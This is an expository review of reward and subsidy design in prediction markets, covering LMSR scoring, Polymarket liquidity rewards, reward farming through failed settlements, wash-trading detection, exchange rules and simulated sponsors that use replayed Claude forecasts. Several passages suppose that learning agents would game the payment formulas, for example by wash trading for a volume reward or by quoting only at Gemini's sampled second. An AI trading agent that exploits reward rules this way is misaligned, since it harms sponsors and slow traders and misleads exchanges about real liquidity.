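A strictly proper scoring rule rewards honest reports, but ten honest reports can all rest on the same knowledge. Suppose ten copies of a model each give an event an 80% chance. A sponsor who pays each copy $1 minus its squared error expects to pay $8.40 for one forecast. In an LMSR with *b* = 100 that opens at 50 cents, the first copy expects to make $19.27 by moving the price to 80 cents, and the other nine expect no profit from moving it further. The sponsor doesn't pay for the repeated forecasts, but the market price can't be a better forecast than the copies already have.

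That assumes the other copies recognize the repetition. If the second copy treats the first one's trade as independent evidence, which would be correct for the two engineers' reports, it will raise the price to 94 cents. When the true chance is 80%, the second copy loses $11.47 on average. A trader that learned from its profits could discover this mistake.

Begin and colleagues' agents had no such opportunity, because they followed a prompt and were never trained on their profits. Even their honesty came from an instruction to find the truth. If agents who are right 70% of the time push the price from 50 to 95 cents, together they lose an average of $24 per question, whereas stopping at 70 cents would earn them $8. Training on outcomes, as Turtel and colleagues did, could correct this overconfidence, but it would not give ten copies of a model different sources of information.

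Giving models different sources does not guarantee an accurate price either. In the LMSR experiment by Galanis, three prompted models each received private signals, and the signals of all three together settled the question. In the typical market, the price of the correct answer ended near $1 in the two easier versions, at 73 cents in a harder one and at 50 cents in the hardest, where the models had to reason about what the others could infer from the trades. Telling the models what had worked in earlier markets did not help. Newer models did better except in the hardest version, where they more often left the price near 50 cents instead of being confidently wrong.

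A useful test would give language models different evidence, show each one the market price after the others had traded, and train them on their LMSR profits. A model could learn which of its evidence was already reflected in the price only under these conditions.

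## Polymarket's payments for posted orders

Polymarket divides a fixed daily pool among traders with resting orders in a market, according to the size and price of those orders. Because the payment depends only on the order book, it can be made every day, whereas a sponsor who pays by a scoring rule has to wait for the event's outcome. Nobody appears to have trained learning agents on Polymarket's formula, so the only evidence is the incentive itself and the blockchain records of what traders have done. Those records show some traders collecting rewards for orders they never meant to honor, and many more trading with themselves, probably to earn a different reward.

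### From an order to a share of the pool

Polymarket adapted its formula from the reward program of dYdX, a crypto derivatives exchange. In the version that Polymarket now publishes, each market has its own pool, a minimum order size and a maximum distance *v* from the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. (Orders below the minimum size do not affect the midpoint.) An order at distance *s* earns this many points per share:

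*S* = *b* [(*v* − *s*)/*v*]²

In the documentation's example, the multiplier *b* is 1 and *v* is 3 cents. A share at the midpoint then earns 1 point, a share one cent away earns 0.44 points, and a share two cents away earns 0.11 points.

Each market has a Yes contract and a No contract, and exactly one of them will pay $1. A bid of 49 cents for Yes is therefore equivalent to an offer to sell No at 51 cents. Polymarket adds up the points for bids on Yes and offers of No, here called the buy side, and separately the points for offers of Yes and bids on No, the sell side. The example has a midpoint of 50 cents and a trader with six orders:

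| Side | Shares | Distance from midpoint | Points per share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 100 | 1 cent | 0.444 | 44.4 |
| Buy | 200 | 2 cents | 0.111 | 22.2 |
| Buy | 100 | 1 cent | 0.444 | 44.4 |
| Sell | 100 | 1.5 cents | 0.250 | 25.0 |
| Sell | 100 | 2 cents | 0.111 | 11.1 |
| Sell | 200 | 0.5 cents | 0.694 | 138.9 |

The totals are 111.1 for the buy side and 175.0 for the sell side. (The documentation labels two of the sell-side orders as a bid on Yes and an offer of No, which its own formula would put on the buy side. The arithmetic is right if they are the opposite orders.)

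The trader's score is then

max[min(*Q*₁, *Q*₂), *Q*₁/*c*, *Q*₂/*c*]

where *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the two totals and *c* is a constant that reduces the score for one-sided quotes. If *c* is above about 1.6, the trader scores 111.1, and the extra 63.9 points on the sell side earn nothing. A maker with orders on one side only gets that side's points divided by *c*.

When the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90, one-sided quotes score zero. Without this exception, a maker could collect rewards with almost no risk by quoting only the safer side. If Yes costs 2 cents, a bid at 1 cent can lose at most 1 cent per share, while an offer at 3 cents can lose 97.

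Polymarket samples the order book at a random moment in every minute and divides each maker's score by the total for all makers. If the other makers in the example score a combined 333.3, the trader gets a quarter of that minute's credit. Polymarket adds up each maker's credit over the day's 1,440 minutes and divides the pool in proportion. A trader who holds a quarter of the credit all day receives $25 from a $100 pool.

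Every minute in which at least one maker qualifies counts equally, however little is on the book, so a small order can earn a full minute's credit if it is the only one. The calculation skips minutes in which nobody qualifies, and the money for those minutes goes to makers who quoted at other times. A maker that qualified in a single sample would collect the whole pool if no one else quoted all day.

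### Scoring without trading

On the bridge contract, the maker's best order is one that earns points but that the engineer is unlikely to trade against. The maker can post more shares further from the midpoint, although 2 cents away it needs nine times as many to earn the same points as at the midpoint. The maker can also join a price where many orders are already waiting. If the exchange fills earlier orders first, as most do, an order at the back of the queue earns the same points as one at the front but is much less likely to trade.

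The maker can also withdraw its orders when news is due. Suppose the city will announce at noon whether the bridge will open in time. A $100 pool pays about 7 cents per minute, so a maker with a fifth of the credit gives up at most 14 cents by withdrawing for ten minutes. If it leaves a bid for 1,000 shares at 49 cents and the news is bad, it can lose $490. If all the makers withdraw together, they give up nothing, because Polymarket pays out the whole pool for the remaining minutes.

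Makers on Polymarket avoid risky moments. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) reports that they sharply reduce the size of their orders as a five-minute Bitcoin contract approaches a close that could go either way. It also reports that in 275 of these markets over about 24 hours, persistent makers made 91% of their profit at settlement and under 9% from buying and selling beforehand. This suggests that they kept their quotes away from prices where traders reacting to news would fill them. But makers would have the same reason to avoid these risks if there were no reward, and the paper does not show that any of them were learning agents.

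The same reasoning applies when a maker chooses a market. If the pools are equal, a maker earns more on a question that has no insiders, so a sponsor with an obscure question has to offer a larger pool to get the same depth.

### A fixed prize for less depth

The pool pays the same total if every maker halves its orders, since each keeps its share of the score. Suppose two makers quote at the same distance from the midpoint and post *q*₁ and *q*₂ shares on each side. Let *R* be the pool and *k* the daily cost of posting a share, which covers expected trading losses and the money tied up. The first maker's profit is

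*R* *q*₁/(*q*₁ + *q*₂) − *kq*₁

Its best size satisfies *Rq*₂/(*q*₁ + *q*₂)² = *k*. When both makers choose their best size, each posts *R*/(4*k*) shares. With a pool of $100, a cost of 1 cent and a minimum order of 100 shares, the possible outcomes include these:

| Shares on each side | First maker's profit | Second maker's profit | Total shares on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 each (Nash) | $25 | $25 | 5,000 |
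| 100 each (cartel) | $49 | $49 | 200 |
| 900 and 100 | $81 | $9 | 1,000 |

The sponsor pays $100 in every row but gets 96% less depth from the cartel than from competing makers. The makers could also widen their quotes together. If both moved from 1 cent to 2 cents away, every score would fall to a quarter of its previous value, but the makers' shares of the $100 would stay the same.

In the cartel, either maker can gain $32 a day by posting 900 shares, so the makers need a way to enforce their restraint unless they fail to discover the larger order. Enforcement would be fairly easy. If the other maker also posted 900 shares, each would earn $41 a day, less than the $49 each earns in the cartel. The order book is public and Polymarket samples it every minute, so the other maker could match the order long before the day's rewards are due. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, language models learned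 a similar habit of copying a rival's last price, although copying order sizes is a different task.

The cartel weakens as the number of makers grows. With *N* identical makers at the Nash benchmark, each earns *R*/*N*², so together they keep *R*/*N* of the pool and spend the rest on providing depth. Two makers keep $50 of the $100 pool, while 32 keep about $3. A lone maker would post the minimum and keep $99. The cases with few makers are relevant to Polymarket, where *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* found that one to three accounts dominate some thin markets.

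Over-pruning bias could also reduce depth. Suppose a Q-learner earns a reward of $5 every day and loses $300 to an insider on one day in a hundred, so quoting earns an average of $2 a day. After a long run of good days, it estimates the value of quoting at close to $5. With a learning rate of 0.15, the first bad day takes the estimate to 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 295 = −$40. The agent then stops quoting, and the sponsor loses a maker that would have profited on average. If the loss were $600 instead, quoting would lose money on average, but the agent would still learn to quote until its first loss. These predictions come from the arithmetic of Q-learning, and a simulation with a reward pool could test them.

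The nearest field evidence concerns a different payment, Polymarket's rebates for makers. When these were introduced in February 2026, quoting became more concentrated among a few accounts. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) interprets this as a sign that professional firms had entered, but the rebates and the concentration only coincided, and the data do not show how those accounts chose their quotes.

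### Rewards for trades that never settled

Until recently, some traders had a more direct way to earn reward points without trading. They could post an attractive order, earn points while it stayed open, and escape the trade when somebody accepted it. Polymarket matches orders on its own servers and settles them on a blockchain shortly afterwards, and these traders could make a matched trade fail before it became final. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines 2.04 million settlements that failed between August 2025 and August 2026, and attributes 994,196 of them to traders who deliberately made the trade fail.

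Shen and colleagues compared the attackers' addresses with Polymarket's reward payments and found that 1,567 of the addresses had received $13,397.65 in total. One address received $4,425.88, a third of the total. It caused 466 failed settlements in three days and completed no trades, which makes it a clear case of reward farming. The other addresses received less than $6 each on average, and some of that may have been for honest quotes. But attackers may also have collected rewards at addresses that the researchers could not link to them.

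Either way, the sum is small compared with the extra $1 million in rewards that Polymarket set aside for short-term crypto markets in August 2026 alone. Most attackers probably aimed instead to keep winning trades and cancel losing ones. Shen and colleagues calculate that the owners of the canceled orders would have lost $103.7 million if the trades had settled.

Polymarket blocked one method of attack in April 2026, and attackers switched to others. On May 4, Polymarket began moving traders' money into wallets that the traders cannot alter between a match and its settlement. The share of settlements that failed fell from about 8% to 0.3% within two days and later averaged 0.04%. The attackers had repeatedly changed their programs to get around Polymarket's defenses. Shen and colleagues present no evidence that any of the programs learned, and developers rewriting code by hand would leave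 the same record.

### Trading with oneself

Wash trading is a much larger problem by volume, but the liquidity formula does not reward it, because payments are for resting orders and a wash trade removes one from the book. Traders have a reason to wash trade only if someone pays for trading volume or might later.

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for it in the complete record of Polymarket's order-book trades from November 2022 to October 2025. A wash trader usually closes its positions quickly so that it can use the same money again. Many honest traders do so too, including market makers, but they trade with all sorts of people, whereas wash traders mostly trade with one another. The method combines the two signs. Each wallet starts with a score *x*⁰, the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position almost completely. The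 method then repeatedly updates the score:

*x* ← ½ (*x*⁰ + the average score of the wallet's trading partners, weighted by volume)

Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other end up with a score of 1. A market maker that always closes its positions, but whose customers have an average score of 0.4, ends up with 0.7. For each market, the method searches for a cutoff between 0.8 and 0.99 that separates a group of wallets trading among themselves from the other wallets. It flags a trade only if both wallets score above the cutoff.

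The method flags 24.2% of the 29 billion shares that changed hands. The weekly percentage began to rise in July 2024, peaked at nearly 60% in December, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the method flags 45% of the shares traded in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in crypto markets.

These percentages are based on the number of shares traded, not their dollar value. The cheapest way to produce volume is to trade shares that cost a fraction of a cent, so a large number of shares may represent little money. In the market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election, traders exchanged 326.5 million shares for only $2.6 million, and the method flags 98.5% of those shares.

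No confirmed list of wash trades exists to check the method against, but some cases are hard to explain as anything else. One network of 1,028 wallets traded 792 million shares, almost all in sports markets, and lost a total of $511. Blockchain transfers show that its money came from a single wallet. The method flags 99.9% of the trading inside this network, but it misses other patterns. For example, it did not flag the trades in a cluster of 1,816 wallets where a central wallet kept at least 3,000 shares while repeatedly selling the rest to other wallets and buying them back.

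Sirolly and colleagues suspect that the traders wanted a share of a future Polymarket token, because crypto companies often give new tokens to their most active users. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time and did not check identities, so one person could run thousands of wallets cheaply. In *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025), Sirolly said that peaks in wash trading were probably linked to rumors about the token, while peaks in genuine trading followed the news. This motive is an inference, but it would explain why most of the clusters kept trading at a small loss.

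The estimates also depend heavily on the method. Fortune (2024) reported that the research firm Chaos Labs considered about a third of the volume in the US presidential market to be likely wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues flagged none in the main Trump and Harris contracts because no cutoff separated a distinct group well enough, so those contracts may still have had some. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied Sirolly and colleagues' scoring method to its own set of deadline markets and flagged 13.8% of shares. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* found a median of 0.97% across 600 markets, but it looked only for wallets trading with themselves and pairs that quickly swapped roles, and it calls its figure a lower bound.

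Weighting by money also lowers the estimate. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), wallets that traded mostly with a few others were 17.7% of all wallets but accounted for only 3.9% of the money spent on purchases. According to TokenPost, the Rutgers statistician Harry Crane considers claims of manipulation exaggerated or politically driven, though his objection does not explain the network that lost $511 on 792 million shares.

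Much of this trading was probably automated. In one market, two wallets passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. But a short fixed script could do that, and no study has traced wash trading to a learning agent. An agent trained to maximize a volume-based reward might well learn to wash trade, because each extra trade would add to the reward at almost no cost.

Some exchanges have paid directly for trading volume. Polymarket US's *Incentive Programs* describes a weekly pool that the exchange divides among participants according to how much each spends on contracts, with limits meant to prevent coordinated trading. Sirolly and colleagues note that Kalshi launched a volume incentive in September 2025 that covered only trades between 3 and 97 cents, which excludes the cheapest shares. Kalshi also checks its customers' identities.

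### How three exchanges limit abuse

The exchanges' reward rules differ mainly in when they sample the order book, what they require from each side and what happens to the money when nobody quotes:

| | Polymarket | Gemini, from November 10, 2026 | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of sample | Random moment in each minute | Fixed time in each minute | Random moment in each second |
| Maker quotes one side only | Reduced score, or none below 10 and above 90 cents | No score | Normal score if others supply the other side |
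| Depth the whole market must reach | None | None | A target of between 100 and 20,000 contracts on each side |
| Money for periods without qualifying quotes | Goes to other periods | Unpaid | Unpaid |

Once a sports event has started, Polymarket makes incoming orders wait briefly before they can trade. A maker could use that delay to post a quote, earn credit toward rewards and cancel before anyone could trade against it. Polymarket therefore sets a minimum age, and counts an order in these markets toward rewards only after it has rested for as long as the delay. Crypto and finance markets also have a short delay but no minimum age, so makers can still do this there. The age rule would not have prevented the failed settlements, because an order could be old enough to qualify and still fail to settle after being matched.

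Gemini's earlier rules required orders of at least 10 contracts, counted no more than 250, and gave a 50% bonus for quoting both sides. The rules it introduced in November require a maker to post at least 100 contracts on each side, with its own bid and offer no more than 10 cents apart. Gemini also removed the cap on size, so a large maker gains nothing by dividing its orders among several accounts.

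The new rules still allow lopsided quotes because Gemini adds the two sides' scores, whereas Polymarket uses the smaller one. In Gemini's example, the midpoint is 50.5 cents, and points per contract fall with the square of the distance from the midpoint. Maker A bids 48 cents, offers at 52 cents and gets 79% of the credit. If it lowered its bid to 42 cents, where it would seldom trade, it would still get 74%.

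Gemini's fixed sampling time is a bigger weakness. A maker that posts its orders for one second per minute, at the right second, could earn the full reward with a sixtieth of the exposure. On Polymarket, the same maker would appear in only one sample in 60 on average. Gemini prohibits quoting without a genuine intention to trade, so it can withhold the reward if it detects the pattern. A learning agent could find this strategy without intending to deceive anyone, because orders outside the sampled second earn no reward and mainly add risk.

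Kalshi has the strongest protection against makers jointly holding back orders. If the target is 2,000 contracts and two makers post only 100 each, neither earns anything. Makers also can't gain by adding depth beyond the target, because only orders that help reach it count. The target therefore works much like a purchase of a fixed amount of depth. But a small maker in an empty market may be unable to reach the target alone, and so has no reason to start posting.

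Kalshi measures distance from the first price at which the orders add up to a fifth of the target, so a tiny order at the top of the book cannot shift that price. Gemini's published formula uses the best bid and offer regardless of their size. However, Kalshi can set its discount for distance to zero, in which case a distant order that helps reach the target counts as much as a close one.

Kalshi also pays selected firms under contract. Its *Market Maker Program* vets applicants' finances, experience and reputation and offers them benefits in return for commitments. Kalshi's 2024 *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* required participants to meet liquidity conditions in designated contracts during specified hours. In a separate Kalshi program for liquidity providers, firms that win an auction receive their reward only if they meet the program's requirements. A firm that is obliged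 to quote at set times risks losing its benefits or reward if it stops quoting before an announcement. But when few firms bid, they may instead compete less in the auction by asking for more money.

The CFTC's staff issued an advisory on such programs on August 12, 2026. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher, the staff is wary of payments that guarantee a profit or cover a market maker's losses, that have no reasonable limit, or that exceed what the program needs. The staff also says exchanges should use disclosed, objective criteria and take particular care when an affiliate acts as market maker. An exchange must submit a new filing if it materially changes the terms, so it can't quietly adjust its formula each time an agent finds a weakness. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope* describes the advisory as staff guidance under existing law, separate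 from the CFTC's proposed rules for event contracts.

### Who benefits from narrower spreads

Even when nobody abuses the rewards, the additional orders may not help everyone. If makers narrow their quotes on quiet days and withdraw when news arrives, a trader who reacts slowly may gain little. Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, illustrates this with 320 simulated markets. The table compares trading costs with little professional support and with at least two of its three forms, which are designated market makers, liquidity rewards and automated trading:

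| Simulated trader | Quiet period, little support | Quiet period, more support | News shock, little support | News shock, more support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and slow | 6.92 | 6.58 | 11.16 | 11.47 |
| Small and fast | 6.82 | 5.96 | 10.86 | 10.61 |
| Large and hedged | 6.27 | 4.91 | 10.29 | 9.35 |

In Dalen's simulation, slow traders gain a little in quiet periods and lose during shocks, while the average quoted spread falls from 6.9 to 6.0 cents. Dalen built this pattern into the simulation and describes its effects as "designed rather than discovered", so it is not evidence that slow traders lose on any real exchange. The simulation contains no learning agents, and the table does not isolate the effect of liquidity rewards. When Dalen estimated the three forms of support separately, automation increased adverse selection during shocks, but the rewards had no clear effect on it.

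The study is more useful as a plan for measurement. Dalen proposes dividing the fall in a group's actual trading costs by the fall in the quoted spread. If the spread narrows by 2 cents and slow traders pay half a cent less, they receive 25% of the improvement. To apply this to real data, researchers would have to identify slow traders at least roughly and separate the effect of a reward from other market changes. Scheduled announcements such as inflation figures would be the cleanest test, because everybody knows when the news will arrive but some traders can react faster.

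## A simulated sponsor with one budget for liquidity, evidence and settlement

An exchange that rewards resting orders pays only for liquidity. A sponsor who wants a good forecast may also have to pay someone to look for evidence and someone else to decide how each contract settles. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a sponsor who pays for all three from one budget. Tuning all parts of the market together raised the paper's measure of market quality by 79%, but nearly all of that gain seems to come from one change to the trading rule.

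### What one contract costs

Each simulated world has 60 candidate contracts, each of which pays if a certain dataset comes out by day 12. On average, three independent pieces of evidence about each contract appear over that time. A monitor that spends effort *m* on a contract finds each piece with probability 1 − exp(−*m*). An LMSR with depth *b* quotes the prices, and a reviewer spends effort *r* on deciding the outcome. Listing the contract costs

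*m* + *b* ln 2 + *r*

where *b* ln 2 is the most the LMSR can lose if it opens at 50 cents. The sponsor has 400 units to spend.

If the sponsor chooses *m* = 1, *b* = 5 and *r* = 2, each contract costs 1 + 3.47 + 2 = 6.47. All 60 contracts then cost 388, and the monitor finds 63% of the evidence. With *m* = 3, the monitor would find 95%, but each contract would cost 8.47 and the sponsor could list only 47 of them.

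Some contracts settle wrongly. The chance of this is

*a* exp[−(*r′*/*ρ* + *γE*)]

where *a* is the ambiguity of the question, *r′* is the review effort left after the reviewer has dealt with repeated reports, and *E* is the amount of independent evidence found. The constants *ρ* and *γ* determine how much effort and evidence help. The sponsor lists a contract only if it expects this chance to be at most 5%.

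The simulation has thirty traders. Twenty are principals, meaning people who have an agent trade for them. Ten of the principals have strong agents, which apply Bayes' rule and ignore repeated reports, and the other ten have weak agents, which misread some evidence and count repeated reports as new. The remaining ten are slow traders, who have only private signals and trade in 30% of the steps.

The market objective, *J*, is the total reduction in squared error from using each listed contract's final price instead of its prior probability, minus 0.5 for each wrong settlement.

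### Four separate goals

In the "separate" design, each part of the market has its own goal:

| Part of the market | Goal | Resulting choice |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker | Lose as little as possible | The smallest *b* |
| Monitor | Post as many reports as possible | *m* = 3, plus repeated reports |
| Reviewer | Cope with the worst case | Enough review for a contract without evidence |
| Exchange | Trade as much as possible | Continuous trading |

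The maker's choice works against the sponsor because an LMSR trader's expected profit is proportional to *b*. A maker that minimizes its losses also minimizes what the market pays for information. Chen and colleagues attribute only the monitor's choice to a learned policy. They assume that the exchange wants volume and therefore assign it continuous trading.

For the "joint" design, they searched a grid for the settings that gave the highest *J* while slow traders lost no more than 2 on average. They tuned the designs on ten worlds and compared them on 40 others, giving each design the same budget and testing hypotheses they had written down beforehand. The joint design raised *J* from 2.62 to 4.69 and did better in 37 of the 40 worlds.

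### One rule behind most of the gain

Under continuous trading, the agents trade before the slow traders in every step. Batch clearing instead collects all the orders in a step and fills them at a single price. Chen and colleagues report that switching to batch clearing raised *J* from 2.53 to 4.69 and the slow traders' average result from −3.4 to +9.2. With no slow traders in the market, the two rules gave the same results.

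Since 4.69 is also the joint design's score, that design apparently scores only 2.53 with continuous trading, slightly less than the separate design's 2.62. Tuning the maker, monitor and reviewer together therefore seems to add nothing unless the trading rule also changes. The separate design lacked batch clearing only because of the assumption about volume. A fairer comparison would add only batch clearing to the separate design, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

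The gain from tuning monitoring and review together fell from 3.0 to −0.3 as *γ*, the usefulness of evidence, rose from 0 to 1. The researchers had expected it to grow, because evidence reduces wrong settlements and a sponsor who tuned the two together could therefore save on review. But a reviewer who prepares for having no evidence still benefits when some arrives.

A test in which the researchers improved a hand-set design one part at a time gives better support for designing the parts together. Making liquidity ideal added 0.37 to *J* when they did it first and nothing when they did it last. Improving information added 0.09 when done first and 0.33 when done last. A sponsor who tested only better information might wrongly conclude that it was hardly worth buying.

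### Payment per report and payment for new evidence

If the sponsor pays the monitor per report, the monitor profits from posting repeats, and there are about two repeats for every original. Under this rule, about 2.2 contracts per world were settled wrongly, compared with 0.8 when the sponsor paid only for new evidence.

Chen and colleagues say that this result holds "largely by construction". In their model, repeated reports use up review effort, and errors rise exponentially as effort falls. If *a* is 0.3, *ρ* is 1 and evidence doesn't help, two units of review leave a 4% chance of error, which rises to 11% if repeated reports take up half of that effort.

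Paying for new evidence raised *J* only from 2.62 to 2.71. Avoiding 1.4 wrong settlements alone should have added about 0.7, so the part of *J* that measures price accuracy must have fallen by about 0.6. The paper does not explain this drop.

### Claude's forecasts, replayed

Chen and colleagues then replaced the invented agents' reading of the evidence with forecasts from two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. They turned the evidence on 180 contracts in six worlds into 481 short news items and reworded these to make 992 repeats. Each model read the news with and without the repeats and gave a probability for each of the 12 days.

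The simulation replayed these forecasts in every version of the market, so differences between versions do not come from asking the models again and getting different answers. But the models never received profits or changed their behavior, so they could not learn to exploit a payment rule or adapt to it.

When the sponsor paid for new evidence, principals represented by Sonnet earned 12.5 ± 2.6 more per episode than those represented by Haiku, and they earned more in all six worlds. When it paid per report, the difference was 2.9 ± 3.9, which could easily be zero. Chen and colleagues did not find out why the profit gap shrank, but it is unlikely that repeats misled the models, because they hardly affected the forecasts. Sonnet's squared error rose from 0.139 to 0.145 and Haiku's fell from 0.151 to 0.150. Neither model made the weak agents' mistake of counting repeats as new evidence.

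People may not notice that a weaker agent is costing them money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded people's goods without asking them to approve the deals. Two of the four parallel marketplaces used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each participant had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5 instead. Chen and colleagues report that the same bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, but that participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair.

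With Claude's forecasts, batch clearing still raised *J*, by 1.09 ± 0.27, but it lowered slow traders' average profit by 0.83 ± 0.63. In the original simulation, it had raised their profit by 12.6. Claude's forecasts were more moderate than the invented agents' beliefs, so the agents did not trade as far ahead of the slow traders even without batch clearing. A sponsor can't promise slow traders that batch clearing will help them without knowing which agents will be in the market.

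Chen and colleagues did not compare any of these markets with a simple average of the forecasts. That comparison matters because models tend to be wrong about the same questions, and a sponsor who already has their forecasts can average them without paying for liquidity.

### A market that pays for evidence

The simulated sponsor can tell new evidence from repeats, but a real one needs a way to do so. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose an LMSR whose *b* falls as traders submit better evidence. If a trader submits evidence and leaves the price at *p*, her expected payment is

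(fall in *b*) × [−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)]

If her evidence lowers *b* from 100 to 90, she expects to earn $6.93 if the price is 50 cents and $3.25 if it is 90 cents. She cannot lose money on such a submission. The limit on the sponsor's loss does not change, because her payment reduces what later traders can earn.

A repeated report should leave *b* unchanged and earn nothing, which requires a quality score that detects repeats, errors and irrelevant material. Other traders are poor judges because anyone who plans to trade later wants *b* to stay high and so has a reason to reject good evidence. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a language model as the judge. A trader could stake money to challenge a decision and would lose the stake if the judge upheld that decision. They acknowledge that the judge would remain a central point of failure.

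When traders buy shares instead of reporting probabilities, the price depends on *b* as well as on the number of shares, so evidence moves the price even if nobody trades. In the example, the price would rise from 90 cents to 92 even if the evidence counted against the event, and somebody would then have to trade the price back down.

Hossain and colleagues also use evidence to settle questions that have no observable outcome, such as which of two language models is better at a task. The market draws the answer at random, favoring the one with more evidence behind it. More randomness reduces what a trader can gain by withholding evidence but makes a wrong answer more likely. Suppose the designer adds enough randomness that a trader with 5 of 100 pieces of evidence can shift an answer's probability by at most 5 percentage points by withholding them. The market would then pick an answer supported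 by 10% of the evidence over one supported by 90% in 17% of draws.

### Spreading the subsidy across prices and time

The LMSR's loss bound limits the total subsidy but does not determine when or at which prices the sponsor spends it. Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026) address both questions in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*. They assume that traders correct the maker's price as soon as news changes the true probability *p*. Let *V*(*p*) be the value of the maker's holdings after that correction. Since this value is zero once the contract settles, *V*(*p*) is also the amount the maker can still expect to lose. For an LMSR with *b* = 100, it is $69.31 at 50 cents, $32.51 at 90 cents and $5.60 at 99 cents.

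The maker loses money to these traders at an average rate of

−½ *V″*(*p*) *G*(*p*)² / *h*(*t*)²

Here *G*(*p*) measures how strongly news moves the price when it is at *p*, and a smaller *h*(*t*) means that news is arriving faster. A maker has uniform loss if this rate is the same fraction of *V*(*p*) at every price. This requires a constant *β* for which

*G*(*p*)² *V″*(*p*) + *βV*(*p*) = 0

A maker can therefore be uniform for one kind of event and not for another. Suppose a contract pays if a team is ahead at the end of a long contest, and the difference in scores drifts up and down at random. With ten days left, the formulas in the paper give these losses per day, as a share of *V*(*p*). The constant-product maker, a common design on crypto exchanges, keeps the product of its holdings of Yes and No shares fixed:

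| Price | Uniform maker | LMSR | Constant-product maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 5.0% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| 10 cents | 5.0% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| 1 cent | 5.0% | 6.4% | 9.1% |

As the price approaches zero, the constant-product maker's loss rate grows without limit, while the LMSR's approaches 10%. The LMSR is thus fairly close to uniform for this kind of event. The difference matters more if outside investors supply the money, because they have a reason to withdraw it at prices where the loss rate is high. A sponsor who cares most about forecasts near 50% might choose a maker that is not uniform.

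Once losses are uniform across prices, the sponsor can decide when to incur them by changing the market's depth on a timetable set in advance. In the contest example, a sponsor might be willing to lose a quarter of its money on average by the end. To lose that money at a constant rate, the sponsor has to reduce the depth in proportion to the square root of the time remaining, because news moves the price more strongly near the end. Moallemi and colleagues also work out a schedule that starts with twice the depth and loses the money earlier. Under that schedule, the sponsor has lost an average of 16.7% of its money by the halfway point, compared with 12.5% at the constant rate.

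The early schedule would suit a sponsor who has to order building materials for the bridge well before it opens. It might also discourage traders from withholding information, because the same trade earns less once the market is shallower. The paper does not model traders who wait or bluff, and it leaves fitting the theory to real price data for later work.

### Fixed rules and learned ones

These timetables are fixed before trading starts, but a learned rule could also react to conditions the sponsor had not foreseen. In *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*, Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026) combine several automated market makers of different depths into one and let a program shift weight among them. In their simulation with two LMSRs, the market became shallower when sustained one-sided buying increased the maker's risk, and deeper when traders made small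 trades back and forth.

Changing the depth of an open market can give traders a riskless profit. Suppose a trader pays $62.01 for 100 shares from an LMSR with *b* = 100, moving the price from 50 to 73 cents. If the program then halves *b* and changes nothing else, the price jumps to 88 cents and she can sell the shares back for $71.69, a profit of $9.68. Nueve and colleagues prevent this by charging a fee that covers the largest possible drop in the cost function when the weights change. They prove that the blended market maker then offers no riskless profit and has a limited loss, though the fee may make very small trades unprofitable.

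How traders would behave once they understood the rule is an open question. A trader with private news might make small trades back and forth until the market deepened, and then earn more by trading on the news. The fees might make this too expensive, but nobody has tested whether they would.

Related work on learned prices gives reason for concern. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes buyers who misreport their personal characteristics because they can see how a seller's pricing rule uses them. The seller then charges too little, and more data does not correct the error because the buyers keep responding to the rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that bidders may also try to influence what an auctioneer's program learns over time. Even without manipulation, a learned mechanism may fail when its participants differ from those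 in its training data.

Traders and regulators can check a fixed rule before anyone uses it, but its flaws also persist. Gemini's liquidity program, for example, will keep sampling the order book at the same second of every minute until somebody changes the formula.

As a compromise, Chen and colleagues suggest training a rule offline, testing it and then freezing it for the life of a contract, with updates only between contracts and on a public schedule. Another compromise appears in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), which has a language model write market mechanisms as computer code that people can read, instead of training a neural network. Chen and colleagues say the sponsor should use the fixed rule if a learned one loses its advantage under such restrictions.

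Their simulation results support a fixed rule. They found the joint design by searching a grid, and the most important change was batch clearing, which a sponsor can explain in a sentence and never has to update. Batch clearing raised *J* on average whenever slow traders were present and made no difference when they were absent, so a sponsor who cares only about *J* does not need a program to decide when to use it. A convincing case for a learned rule would require testing it with traders who also learn, which neither this simulation nor the one by Nueve and colleagues included.
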